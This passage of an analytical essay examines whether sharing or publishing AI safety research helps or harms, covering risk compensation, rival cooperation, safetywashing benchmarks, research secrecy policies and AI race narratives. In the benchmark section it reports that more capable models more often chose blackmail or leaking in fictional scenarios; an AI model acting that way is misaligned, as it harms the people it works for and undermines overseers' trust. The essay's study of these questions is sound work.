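In the model, better safety knowledge can even leave total risk higher than if nobody had discovered it, but only if the improvement carries over to every level of performance and the rule that decides who wins has a particular mathematical form. Modeling Cooperation considers both assumptions quite restrictive and thinks the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice, so the more serious worry is that sharing achieves little.

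### How much faster would a developer have to go?

Suppose a developer's risk of disaster equals its speed multiplied by a hazard rate, the risk that each unit of speed adds. At a speed of 1 and a hazard rate of 0.10, the risk is 10%. A rival then shares a method that halves the hazard rate to 0.05. If the developer's speed stays the same, its risk falls to 5%. If its speed rises to 1.5, the risk is 7.5%, still below the original 10%. The risk exceeds 10% only if the developer more than doubles its speed.

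Whether it would do that depends on how quickly extra speed loses its value. Suppose the developer would lose 10 units of whatever it cares about in a disaster. Before it receives the method, each extra unit of speed adds 0.10 × 10 = 1 to its expected losses, and afterwards only 0.5. The developer accelerates as long as extra speed is worth more than the expected losses it adds, so once it has the method, it stops when the value of extra speed has halved from 1 to 0.5. The table shows three ways that value might decline, each chosen so that the developer starts at a speed of 1.

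| Value of a little extra speed, at speed v | New speed | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1/v² (declines quickly) | 1.41 | 7.1% |
| 1/v | 2 | 10% |
| 1/√v (declines slowly) | 4 | 20% |

A simple contest can produce the middle row. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 4 units, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined speed. When both are moving at speed v, a developer that increases its speed by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/(4v). With a prize of 4, this is worth ε/v, or 1/v for each unit of extra speed. Halving the hazard rate therefore leads both developers to double their speed. Each still has an even chance of winning and still runs a 10% risk, so the method has not made anyone safer. They do finish sooner, which may benefit the public if the technology is useful.

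Real developers can't accelerate without limit. Modeling Cooperation uses the term "performance boundary" for the point beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. If neither developer in this contest could exceed a speed of 2, the first halving of the hazard rate would still not reduce the risk. A second halving, to 0.025, would cut each developer's risk to 5%, because neither could go any faster. A safety breakthrough may therefore have to be large to reduce the danger.

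### Are developers holding back?

A developer that is already at its limit cannot respond to a safety method by speeding up. Modeling Cooperation concludes, somewhat oddly, that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious, since such companies are likely to be at their limit already. Small improvements are more likely to backfire with companies that have been somewhat careful, because they have room to become more reckless.

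Sharing a safety method seems to reduce the danger, but only if careless companies use it. If the method costs money or slows the system down even slightly, the companies that would benefit most may be the least likely to adopt it. Sharing is most likely to help when the method adds little expense or delay, or when companies would want it anyway because it makes their products more reliable.

It is harder to say how much developers are currently holding back. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay that uses AI as its running example, leaves open whether the effect should be large or small in AI. A reader commenting on the essay argued that the effect requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that developers are achieving much less than they could if they weren't worried about safety. The reader did not think this was happening and found it plausible that it never would, in which case safety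 work would be straightforwardly good.

That may not follow, because a company makes more than one decision about speed. It can train new models as fast as its computers allow and still delay a launch because a test went badly. If a rival's method fixes the problem, the launch goes ahead. This may be a clear improvement, or the fix may be just good enough to end the delay. So compensation could affect deployment decisions even in an industry that is otherwise going at full speed.

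### Sharing with the leader or the laggard

The model by Trager and colleagues suggests that the effect of sharing a safety method depends on how much room the recipient has to accelerate. Whether the recipient is ahead or behind is only a rough guide to that. A laggard already working near its limit to catch up can do little with a pure safety method except become safer, while a leader with room to speed up might use the same method to extend its lead.

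Emery-Xu and colleagues nevertheless find a reason to help the leader. In their model, when the loser of the race can also cause a disaster, the leader is tempted to leave safety to others. They therefore tentatively suggest giving stronger competitors more incentive to be careful, for example by sharing safety knowledge with them. Risk compensation complicates this advice, because a leader that is neglecting safety and could still go faster might respond to the shared knowledge by speeding up.

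When the rival is behind, the more important concern is what else it learns from the safety method. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a moderately hostile laggard holds off on risky technology unless it catches up, so a safety method that leaves the gap unchanged should be fairly safe to share with it. A method that also improves capability could close the gap and lead the laggard to deploy the risky technology.

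The donor could also ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and inspects them for signs of weapons work. Each side must find it in its own interest to keep to the pact. When being ahead is very valuable, this happens only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. A plausible explanation is that a laggard close behind would rather try to win, and a leader far in front has little reason to share discoveries in exchange for restraint.

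A bargain like this deals with risk compensation more directly than a gift does, because the recipient gives up some of its freedom to accelerate. But the leader has to be able to tell whether the laggard is keeping its promise, and it can't take back what it has already taught. Sharing the discoveries in stages would help with the second problem, since the leader could stop if the laggard cheated.

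### Nuclear locks

In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's study of such transfers, *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), to explain why this one was possible. Both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

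The second condition is harder to meet. A lock would fail it if nobody could describe the lock without also describing how the warhead works. Some AI safety methods may be separable, as the early locks were. For example, a test for whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice can often be described without describing the system it tests. A method that changes how a developer trains its most advanced model is much harder to separate from the model.

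The locks could in principle have encouraged the Soviets to take more risks, since a government that trusts its locks might spread its weapons more widely or keep more of them ready to fire. But a lock doesn't make a missile more accurate or an arsenal larger, so it offers no direct advantage over a rival. An AI developer that needs less time for safety work can use the time it saves to improve capability. Sharing safety methods is therefore likely to be harder to justify for AI than for nuclear weapons.

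The case is also better evidence that rivals can share a safety device than that sharing it reduced the danger. We can't tell from the fact that the designs reached Moscow how many Soviet weapons had locks because of them.

There is slightly better evidence of results from a later programme with a different aim, keeping nuclear weapons and materials away from terrorists. The Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* describes more than two decades of joint work by the United States and Russia on modern systems for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. American cooperation with China lasted nearly as long but was more limited. The Stanley Center concludes that security improved in all three countries through both independent and cooperative efforts, so sharing explains only part of the improvement. Terrorists were also a common enemy, so helping a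 rival keep bombs away from them did not make the rival more dangerous to the state that helped.

Even an arrangement with such obvious benefits can break down. China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing about ten years ago. According to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026, but unofficially.

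### Which AI safety work could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of technical safety work states could do together without helping each other too much. They use four criteria:

- whether the cooperation would advance the most capable AI systems in general;
- whether it would help the rival catch up or pull ahead;
- whether it would expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid or computer networks;
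- whether it would give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then judge four areas of work. Verification means checking claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a developer used to train one. Protocols are agreed procedures and standards, including common definitions of an AI incident. Infrastructure includes shared computers and research software. Evaluations are tests of what a system can do and how safely it behaves.

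| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival | Exposes secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

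Bucknall and colleagues conclude that states can cooperate more easily on protocols and verification than on the other two areas, but they don't advise states to avoid any of the four. The order of the rows follows from their ratings.

Protocols do well because they mostly write down what everyone already knows, which also means they may not teach a rival much. They are more useful for getting states to use the same thresholds and definitions. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that governments and companies sometimes use standard-setting to promote their own interests.

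Sharing evaluation methods can be risky because a good test tries to find the most a system can do, and techniques for this can also make the system more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which improves its performance on many tasks. Tests for help with biological or chemical weapons involve specialist knowledge that a state may not want to share, and a precise measure of a dangerous ability gives a hostile developer a target. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less risk, so what a test measures can matter more than the fact that it is a test.

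A rival that helps design a verification system could leave a hidden flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying outsiders to find weaknesses.

The ratings are the judgements of a large group of researchers, and nobody has tested them. They cover only the risks of cooperating, so an area rated low-risk isn't necessarily worth the effort. The four areas also leave out most of the techniques for making a model behave well in the first place, which a rival might want most. None of the criteria covers risk compensation. A state could share a method that meets all four criteria and gives away no secrets, and the rival might still use the added safety to develop AI faster.

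Scientists from rival countries already work together on AI safety to some extent. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common home of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author. A government may have little left to withhold from a rival about safety methods that appear in such papers.

More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed similar questions at a conference in Singapore in April 2025. The participants included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, all in a personal capacity. The resulting statement of research priorities, the *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), identifies "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would benefit from sharing even with competitors.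 These areas include certain verification methods, risk management standards and risk evaluations. The first specific example is carefully defined risk thresholds, the points at which a developer must act because a system has become too dangerous.

This is useful evidence that researchers on both sides of the rivalry find the idea acceptable. It is weaker evidence that the idea is correct, because Song and colleagues cite Bucknall and colleagues for the claim. Song and colleagues are also more willing to include evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the harder areas.

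Song and colleagues justify sharing by arguing that no company or country benefits from an AI incident. That is convincing for a catastrophe but less convincing for a small accident, which could send one company's customers to its competitor. They also compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on safety information and standards. But regulators must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, so neither manufacturer can freely drop other precautions after adopting a shared safety improvement. AI developers have much more room to do that wherever no regulator sets a comparable minimum.

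## Can publishing safety research speed up dangerous AI?

Risk compensation arises when a safety method works and developers respond by going faster. A safety paper can also do harm when readers use what they learn from it for other purposes. The method may make AI systems more capable, so that dangerous systems arrive sooner. A criminal or a repressive government may misuse it. The paper may also draw attention to a promising technique by showing that serious researchers think it is worth trying.

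Researchers can sometimes prevent misuse by leaving a few details out of a paper, but this does little to avoid drawing competitors' attention to a line of research, since they may learn where to look from the title alone.

### Training from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers and pick the better ones. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then trains the language model to give answers the second model scores highly. Researchers developed the method partly for safety, since it lets people teach a system goals they can't write down as rules.

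Reinforcement learning from human feedback also made language models much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched later that year, used the same approach, and its success drew money and competitors into the field.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) sets out the arguments about whether training AI systems on human preferences counts as safety research. One objection is that people prefer intelligent assistants, so training a system to please them largely means training it to be more capable. Companies also tend to collect preferences about commercial tasks such as writing code and summarising documents. Supporters reply that a system's abilities are separate from its goals. In an unfamiliar situation, a system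 might keep its abilities but lose the goal its developer intended, so somebody has to work on the goal.

Both sides could be right, because a method can improve both a system's aims and its usefulness. It is harder to tell how much later the useful version would have arrived without the safety research. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make language models follow instructions, and they would probably have found some way to do it. Publication may have brought ChatGPT and its rivals forward by several years or by a few months, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

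Censors can also use the method. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, point out that whoever chooses and instructs the raters can train a model to promote an ideology. They cite reports that China's internet regulator requires companies to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. They want researchers to continue, and recommend competition between models, better auditing, public education and more thought about misuse. Their examples show that governments use these methods, but not that publication was necessary for this. A large Chinese company could probably have developed the methods by itself.

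### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, for example which internal parts produce a particular answer. Their work might eventually let developers detect a system that hides its aims, and it might also help engineers see why a design performs badly.

In at least one clear case, published safety research helped people who were trying to build a more efficient language model. Researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that notice an earlier pattern in a text and continue it. In 2022 a team led from Stanford was designing H3, an alternative to the standard architecture for language models. The team used a test based on induction heads to find out what its kind of model lacked, then changed the design. The harm seems to have been small, since H3 did not replace the standard architecture.

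Supporters of publishing can argue that most interpretability findings describe one model after training and offer little help in training a better one. They can also argue that much of the recent growth in capability came from more computing power and data, which doesn't require anyone to understand the resulting model. But researchers understood models poorly during this period. If they come to understand them well, that knowledge should be much more useful for improving models, so interpretability research could seem harmless until it produces that understanding.

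### How closely does safety track capability?

Ren and colleagues tried to replace such arguments with measurement. They gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score was the single combination of results that best separated the models. They then checked whether models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on tests promoted as measures of safety. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, 0% that they were unrelated, and −100% that one was the reverse of the other.

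| Safety test (a higher score is safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers that people would prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Three tests of social bias | −37% to 33% |
| Resisting three kinds of jailbreak, or attempts to get round a model's safeguards | −43% to −28% |
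| Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −88% to −81% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 68% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests were closely tied to general capability. A company could improve its scores on those tests by building a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

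The study compared finished models, so it can't show that any safety paper made AI more capable. But it does show that a researcher trying to raise scores on a test such as MT-Bench may end up doing ordinary capability research. The tests at the bottom of the table are better for identifying work that developers wouldn't do anyway, because the problems they measure get worse as models improve. Ren and colleagues did not cover interpretability because it had no well-established tests.

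Two larger or more detailed checks appeared in 2026. In one, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and kept 48 for their main analysis. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with scores on other tests with the same label. More capable models tended to do worse on the privacy and unsafe behaviour tests. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests were an exception. Models that did well on them also tended to refuse harmless requests, which is a different trait from capability. The findings held for models released both before and after October 2024.

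The two studies' apparent disagreement about bias depends largely on the choice of test. BBQ, a widely used test, contains questions that can lead a model to rely on a stereotype. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with reasoning ability than with results on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had found the same kind of problem with one half of BBQ, where the text gives the answer and a model can find it through good reading comprehension.

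*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same safety test can correlate strongly or weakly with general knowledge, depending on how it is scored. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an AI agent did and decides whether the agent acted unsafely. When accuracy was averaged across safe and unsafe records, its correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.71. When only accuracy on safe records was counted, the correlation was 0.16. That second figure had been 0.85 for the first nine models tested, and the full comparison had only 20 models, so the final figures may also be unreliable.

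They also found that more capable models were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safe behaviour). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports similar signs in several other agent tests but describes the evidence as preliminary.

A paper's "safety" label is a poor guide to whether the work will speed up AI. A better check would be to apply the method to a model and measure the model's safety and capability before and after. If only safety improves, there is much less reason to worry about publishing.

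### The case for withholding

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, adopted the best-known policy of secrecy about safety research. Nate Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that MIRI would keep most of its findings private and publish one only after an explicit decision, which would usually require a specific safety benefit.

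MIRI was trying to become less confused about basic concepts, such as what it means for a system to pursue a goal. Soares thought its ideas might turn out to be like interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation but doesn't make computers faster. In that case, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. But they might instead be like probability theory, which doesn't tell anyone how to build a program that recognises cats but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Publishing them could then help people build dangerous systems years later. Soares thought it very hard to tell the two cases apart in advance, so he regarded insights close to safety as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless".

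There were other reasons for the policy. Researchers reported that when they expected to publish, they held back from promising ideas because they first had to consider where each one might lead. They said they thought more freely in closed sessions. Soares also thought that writing for outsiders took time, and that few of them could use half-finished ideas anyway. These are reasons to delay writing up even harmless work. But the reports of freer thinking are weak evidence, since they come from people who already favoured the policy.

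MIRI expected to find it harder to recruit and judge new staff, attract donors, get feedback, and help researchers elsewhere. It accepted these difficulties partly because it had more money than before and no longer regarded outreach as its main strength.

Conjecture, an AI safety company founded in 2022, worried more about leaks. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers information that would speed up AGI development, and lists five examples. Three are code, techniques and theories that make training faster. The other two are Conjecture's use of, and interest in, published techniques for faster training, which staff must not reveal. Outsiders could already read about these techniques, but they would learn from Conjecture's interest which ones were worth their time.

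Conjecture's policy sorts projects into secret (for named individuals), private (for certain groups) and public. Conjecture justifies these barriers by saying that "trust does not scale". If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that they all do is 74% (0.99^30). At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%.

Conjecture hoped that shared rules would help safety organisations cooperate, because two groups could talk freely once each knew how the other handled secrets. This seems plausible for a small circle of allies who care about their reputations, but the rules would help much less between companies competing for customers or between hostile states. The policy is also much clearer about who decides what is dangerous than about how they should decide. Apart from the five examples, it leaves most of that to project leaders and a coordinator.

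### The case for publishing

A mistaken safety claim can be dangerous because a developer may rely on it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety claims need much stronger evidence than ordinary claims about performance. It calls for full transparency about methods and systematic attempts to break them. Outsiders cannot examine a method or try to break it if it is kept secret.

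Because R-Judge's records and scoring code were available, Wang and colleagues could audit it and work out that a program answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on the test's main measure. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A company using R-Judge privately might have chosen the wrong model and never noticed.

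Publishing also helps safety groups recruit. Bostrom notes that researchers like to work where they can publish, since papers build their reputations, and that this probably matters most to the best young researchers. A secretive safety group may therefore lose them to a company that lets them publish capabilities research.

The strongest argument for publishing is probably that the developer most likely to cause a disaster may not be the one that invented the safety method, and it can't use a method it has never heard of. Soares accepts that MIRI's findings would eventually have to reach the people who build AI. He disagrees with advocates of publishing mainly about when to share the findings, and whether to share them with everyone or only with those who would use them responsibly. Delay also gives others less time to build on the work, and they may waste effort rediscovering it.

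### What became of the policies

MIRI reported at the end of 2020 that its private research had made limited progress, and it began to reconsider its strategy. By 2024 it had put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research. MIRI had faced the drawbacks of secrecy that Soares listed without getting the breakthrough that was supposed to justify them. Other researchers also learned little from the failure, because they couldn't see what MIRI had tried. This doesn't prove that secrecy was a mistake, since the research was speculative and could easily have failed even if MIRI had published it.

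Conjecture planned to review its rules every quarter. Its caution about technical details did not stop it from publishing an outline of its main research programme in 2023. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether the rules prevented any harm, because they cannot observe the leaks that would have happened without them. Any organisation with a policy of this kind can see the drawbacks for itself but will find it almost impossible to demonstrate the benefits to anyone else.

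### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for assessing the danger of misuse, based on whether publishing a finding helps people who want to do harm more than it helps people trying to prevent it.

How much a publication helps attackers depends partly on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or learning it from each other, and whether they could apply it if they read it. Attackers in a middle range of ability gain most, because they can use the finding but could not have made it themselves. Who falls in that range depends on what researchers release. A scientific insight helps skilled groups that had not quite reached it, working code helps less skilled ones, and a trained model helps those who can't afford the computing power to train their own.

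The same two considerations apply to defenders, but Shevlane and Dafoe add three more: whether publication will bring more people to work on a defence, whether there is an effective defence to find, and how difficult it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Attackers often find software weaknesses on their own, programmers can usually write a fix within weeks, and an automatic update can deliver it. Many computer security researchers therefore publish a weakness once the manufacturer has had time to fix it. Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building. Publication is even harder to justify in nuclear engineering, since a design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

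Shevlane and Dafoe think AI often resembles the locks more than the software, because the weaknesses it exploits are hard to fix. For example, criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. That attack works because people recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. Programs that detect AI-made material help less than one might expect, because attackers can use them to select material that escapes detection. They tentatively conclude that publication would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They stress that this isn't a complete argument for secrecy, because it leaves out the other benefits of open science.

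Their framework suggests different answers for different kinds of safety research. If someone finds a way round the safeguards of a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can fix the problem for every user at once, much as with software. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies, and publishing the weakness helps attackers for as long as people use them.

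The framework also covers carelessness, which matters more than malice in a race between developers. The concern is then developers who would use a finding to build a powerful system without enough precautions. In this case, defenders can also try to fix the technology itself before publishing.

### A race between two dates

The danger of speeding up AI depends on how much publication speeds up safety work compared with AI development. Suppose that safety researchers working in private need 66 months to learn how to control a dangerous kind of system, and that somebody will build one in 60 months. If the researchers publish, help from outsiders cuts the safety work by 15%, to 56.1 months. But the papers also help the builders. If they make the system arrive 5% sooner, after 57 months, the safety work is still finished first, but it is late if the system arrives more than 6.5% sooner.

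Even in the 8% case, the researchers have reason to publish, because safety would then be less than one month late, compared with six months if they keep quiet. Nobody knows such dates precisely, so comparing probabilities makes more sense. The last column below gives these probabilities, assuming that the true gap between the dates follows a bell curve around the estimate, with a standard deviation of 12 months.

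| | Safety ready | Danger arrives | Chance that safety is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 66 months | 60 months | 31% |
| Publish, danger comes 5% sooner | 56.1 months | 57 months | 53% |
| Publish, danger comes 8% sooner | 56.1 months | 55.2 months | 47% |

On these assumptions, publishing improves the odds unless it brings the danger forward by more than 16.5%. Even when it improves the odds, it leaves everyone less time to prepare in other ways, almost five months less in the 8% case. The result reverses for research that helps the builders more. If publication shortened the safety work by only 5% and brought the danger forward by 15%, the safety work would take 62.7 months and the danger would arrive in 51, so the chance of being ready in time would fall to about 16%.

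The percentages describe a large body of research, and a single paper might shift either date by only hours. They are also guesses, and the answer depends almost entirely on them. Soares suggests that the acceleration would be small if the danger is close, because developers would have little time to turn a deep new idea into a more capable system. Outsiders would also have less time to contribute to safety, but they could apply a finished method fairly quickly. A short deadline therefore seems to strengthen the case for publishing methods that already work more than the case for publishing early theoretical ideas.

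### When does withholding work?

The example holds only if researchers can keep the knowledge from spreading by staying silent. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to do this in early 1939, shortly after German chemists reported splitting the uranium atom. He realised that a bomb might be possible if each split released enough neutrons to split further atoms, so he asked physicists in the United States and France not to publish their measurements. Enrico Fermi and others in New York reluctantly agreed to wait, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published in March and again in April. The New York physicists then saw little point in holding back and published too. Before the end of April, German physicists had written to their government about nuclear explosives.

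A second attempt at secrecy was more successful. From 1940, American scientists arranged for journals to hold back papers on fission, and Fermi's finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor stayed secret. A German measurement with less pure graphite gave a discouraging result, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much difference the secrecy made. In 1942, however, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

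OpenAI had limited control over GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews, so it described its method but released the larger versions of the trained model only in stages. Two master's students at Brown University then trained and published their own version. They wanted to show that a malicious group could easily do the same and that partial secrecy was therefore futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, also objected that OpenAI was waiting several months, while computer security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a weakness. OpenAI released the largest version that November.

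The students proved that withholding the model couldn't stop a capable group that had the published method and enough computing power. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, OpenAI still delayed people who could have used the model but couldn't have built it. That delay is useful only if someone uses the time to prepare a defence.

Krakovna argued in 2016 that papers are safer to share than code, because other researchers often struggle to reproduce a result from a paper alone. The case of GPT-2 suggests that this protection is real but may last only a few months.

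Szilard's first attempt failed because one group refused to join. Shevlane and Dafoe reject researchers' common excuse that their own silence would be pointless because someone else will soon publish the same thing. They tell researchers to ask instead which policy they would want the whole field to follow. That is a sensible way to write a common rule, but it is less helpful to a researcher whose rivals have not accepted the rule, as Fermi found when the Paris results appeared.

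Withholding safety research works best when very few groups could make the discovery, all of them agree to keep quiet, and their silence doesn't reveal what they are hiding. Most AI safety research today doesn't meet these conditions, because many companies and universities in several countries work on similar problems. They could probably keep a specific weakness secret for the weeks it takes to fix. Keeping a general method secret for years would require much closer cooperation, including with the rivals they might most want to hide it from.

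## Does writing about an AI race make one more likely?

A paper about an AI race can change what readers expect, even though it contains no new algorithm that could help a rival catch up. If officials and executives read that a rival is racing, they may start to race themselves. Even if the claim was false, the rival may then start racing in response. Papers that warn against racing could also have this effect, since they too spread the idea that a race is under way. The usual defence of such papers is that people can't prevent a danger unless someone has described it.

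### The dangers of race talk

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the dangers of talking about an AI race from those of an actual race. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because fear that the other side will win makes patient discussion harder and may set off a real race. An actual race encourages developers to cut corners on safety and increases the risk of conflict, whoever wins. Victory also risks giving one group too much power.

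They thought talk of a race had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they wanted researchers to consider describing AI development in ways that would encourage collaboration.

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) goes further and claims that a race makes precautions and cooperation less likely whether it is real or only a story. That seems too strong, because a politician's talk of a race gives a company with no serious competitor little reason to drop a safety test.

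Ó hÉigeartaigh's later work is more sceptical that the race with China exists. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based largely on a 2026 paper he co-wrote, gives some of the evidence. China's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The government also hasn't made the concerted effort to pool the country's computing power that a serious state project to build AGI would require.

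This is decent evidence about China's public priorities, but a government could leave a secret project out of its published plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have also said they want to build AGI. Chinese companies spend much less on it than American ones, but that may partly reflect a shortage of money and advanced chips.

If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, American policy rests partly on a false belief about a rival. Something similar happened in the late 1950s.

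### The missile gap

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, using a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958 the American columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that by 1961 the Soviets would have 1,000 intercontinental missiles and the United States 70. Official estimates were lower but still allowed for several hundred Soviet missiles. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

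President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed. American U-2 spy planes had found no sign of a large Soviet missile force, but they had photographed only part of the country, and he wouldn't reveal the flights to win the argument. Satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and the United States turned out to be ahead. By September 1961 American intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25, and later evidence suggests that only about four were operational.

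The mistaken belief in a missile gap added to the pressure for more missiles. Kennedy sped up the Minuteman and Polaris programmes early in 1961, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although it had learned that the belief was wrong before most of them were built. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The belief was not the only cause, since the air force wanted even more missiles and Congress was sympathetic. But the case suggests that better information can correct a belief fairly quickly and still come too late to stop the weapons programmes that the belief encouraged.

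The correction also carried a risk. In October 1961 the Kennedy administration announced that America was stronger than the Soviet Union, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff. Some historians think this helped persuade him to put missiles in Cuba the following year.

Less writing about missiles might have reduced the political pressure, but it wouldn't have revealed how many there were. Eisenhower's silence about his best evidence probably helped the error persist. A similar error about AI would be harder to correct because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capabilities as they can count missiles. Satellites may show a large data centre, but not whether its owner is trying to build superintelligence.

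### The case for discussing the danger

GoodAI, a Czech company trying to build general AI, decided in 2017 to discuss the race as publicly as possible. Six people attended the first workshop, in Prague that May. *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017) reports that the group wanted open safety research and a kind of "AI safety helpline" that any developer could use without revealing its identity or project. This would let a secretive company get safety advice without first trusting its competitors. The group also wanted further study of forms of cooperation that seem helpful but might reduce safety, citing the 2013 model in which teams that know more about each other take greater risks.

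Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh both attended the second workshop, held in Tokyo in October 2017, a month before the date on their paper. According to Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, the participants thought that developers who are open about their goals and act consistently are more likely to form lasting alliances. They favoured looking for solutions in public because openness builds trust and lets people from many fields contribute. They also reasoned that if a race is already happening, keeping quiet about it achieves nothing.

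They worried that alarming media coverage could lead to excessive regulation. That worry suited an AI company's interests, but this doesn't make the arguments for openness wrong. They also listed, as an unanswered question, how open people should be about publishing "solutions" to the race. The question is sensible because a plan for catching cheats could also show them what to avoid.

GoodAI then offered prizes for ideas. *Solving the AI Race finalists* (Rosa, 2018) reports that 194 people from 41 countries registered and that the company received 59 entries. Six shared $15,000, but the judges decided that none offered a complete solution. A GoodAI article that September concluded that collaboration was essential and that finding the right incentives for it remained one of the biggest challenges. The project produced ideas, but there is no sign that any major developer changed its behaviour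 because of them, so it gives little evidence on whether public discussion works.

Public discussion may have had more effect in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for slower development. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Rivals can hardly agree to slow down unless someone first says they are going too fast. But expressing support requires little sacrifice, and critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect established companies.

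### Warning about a race and urging people to win it

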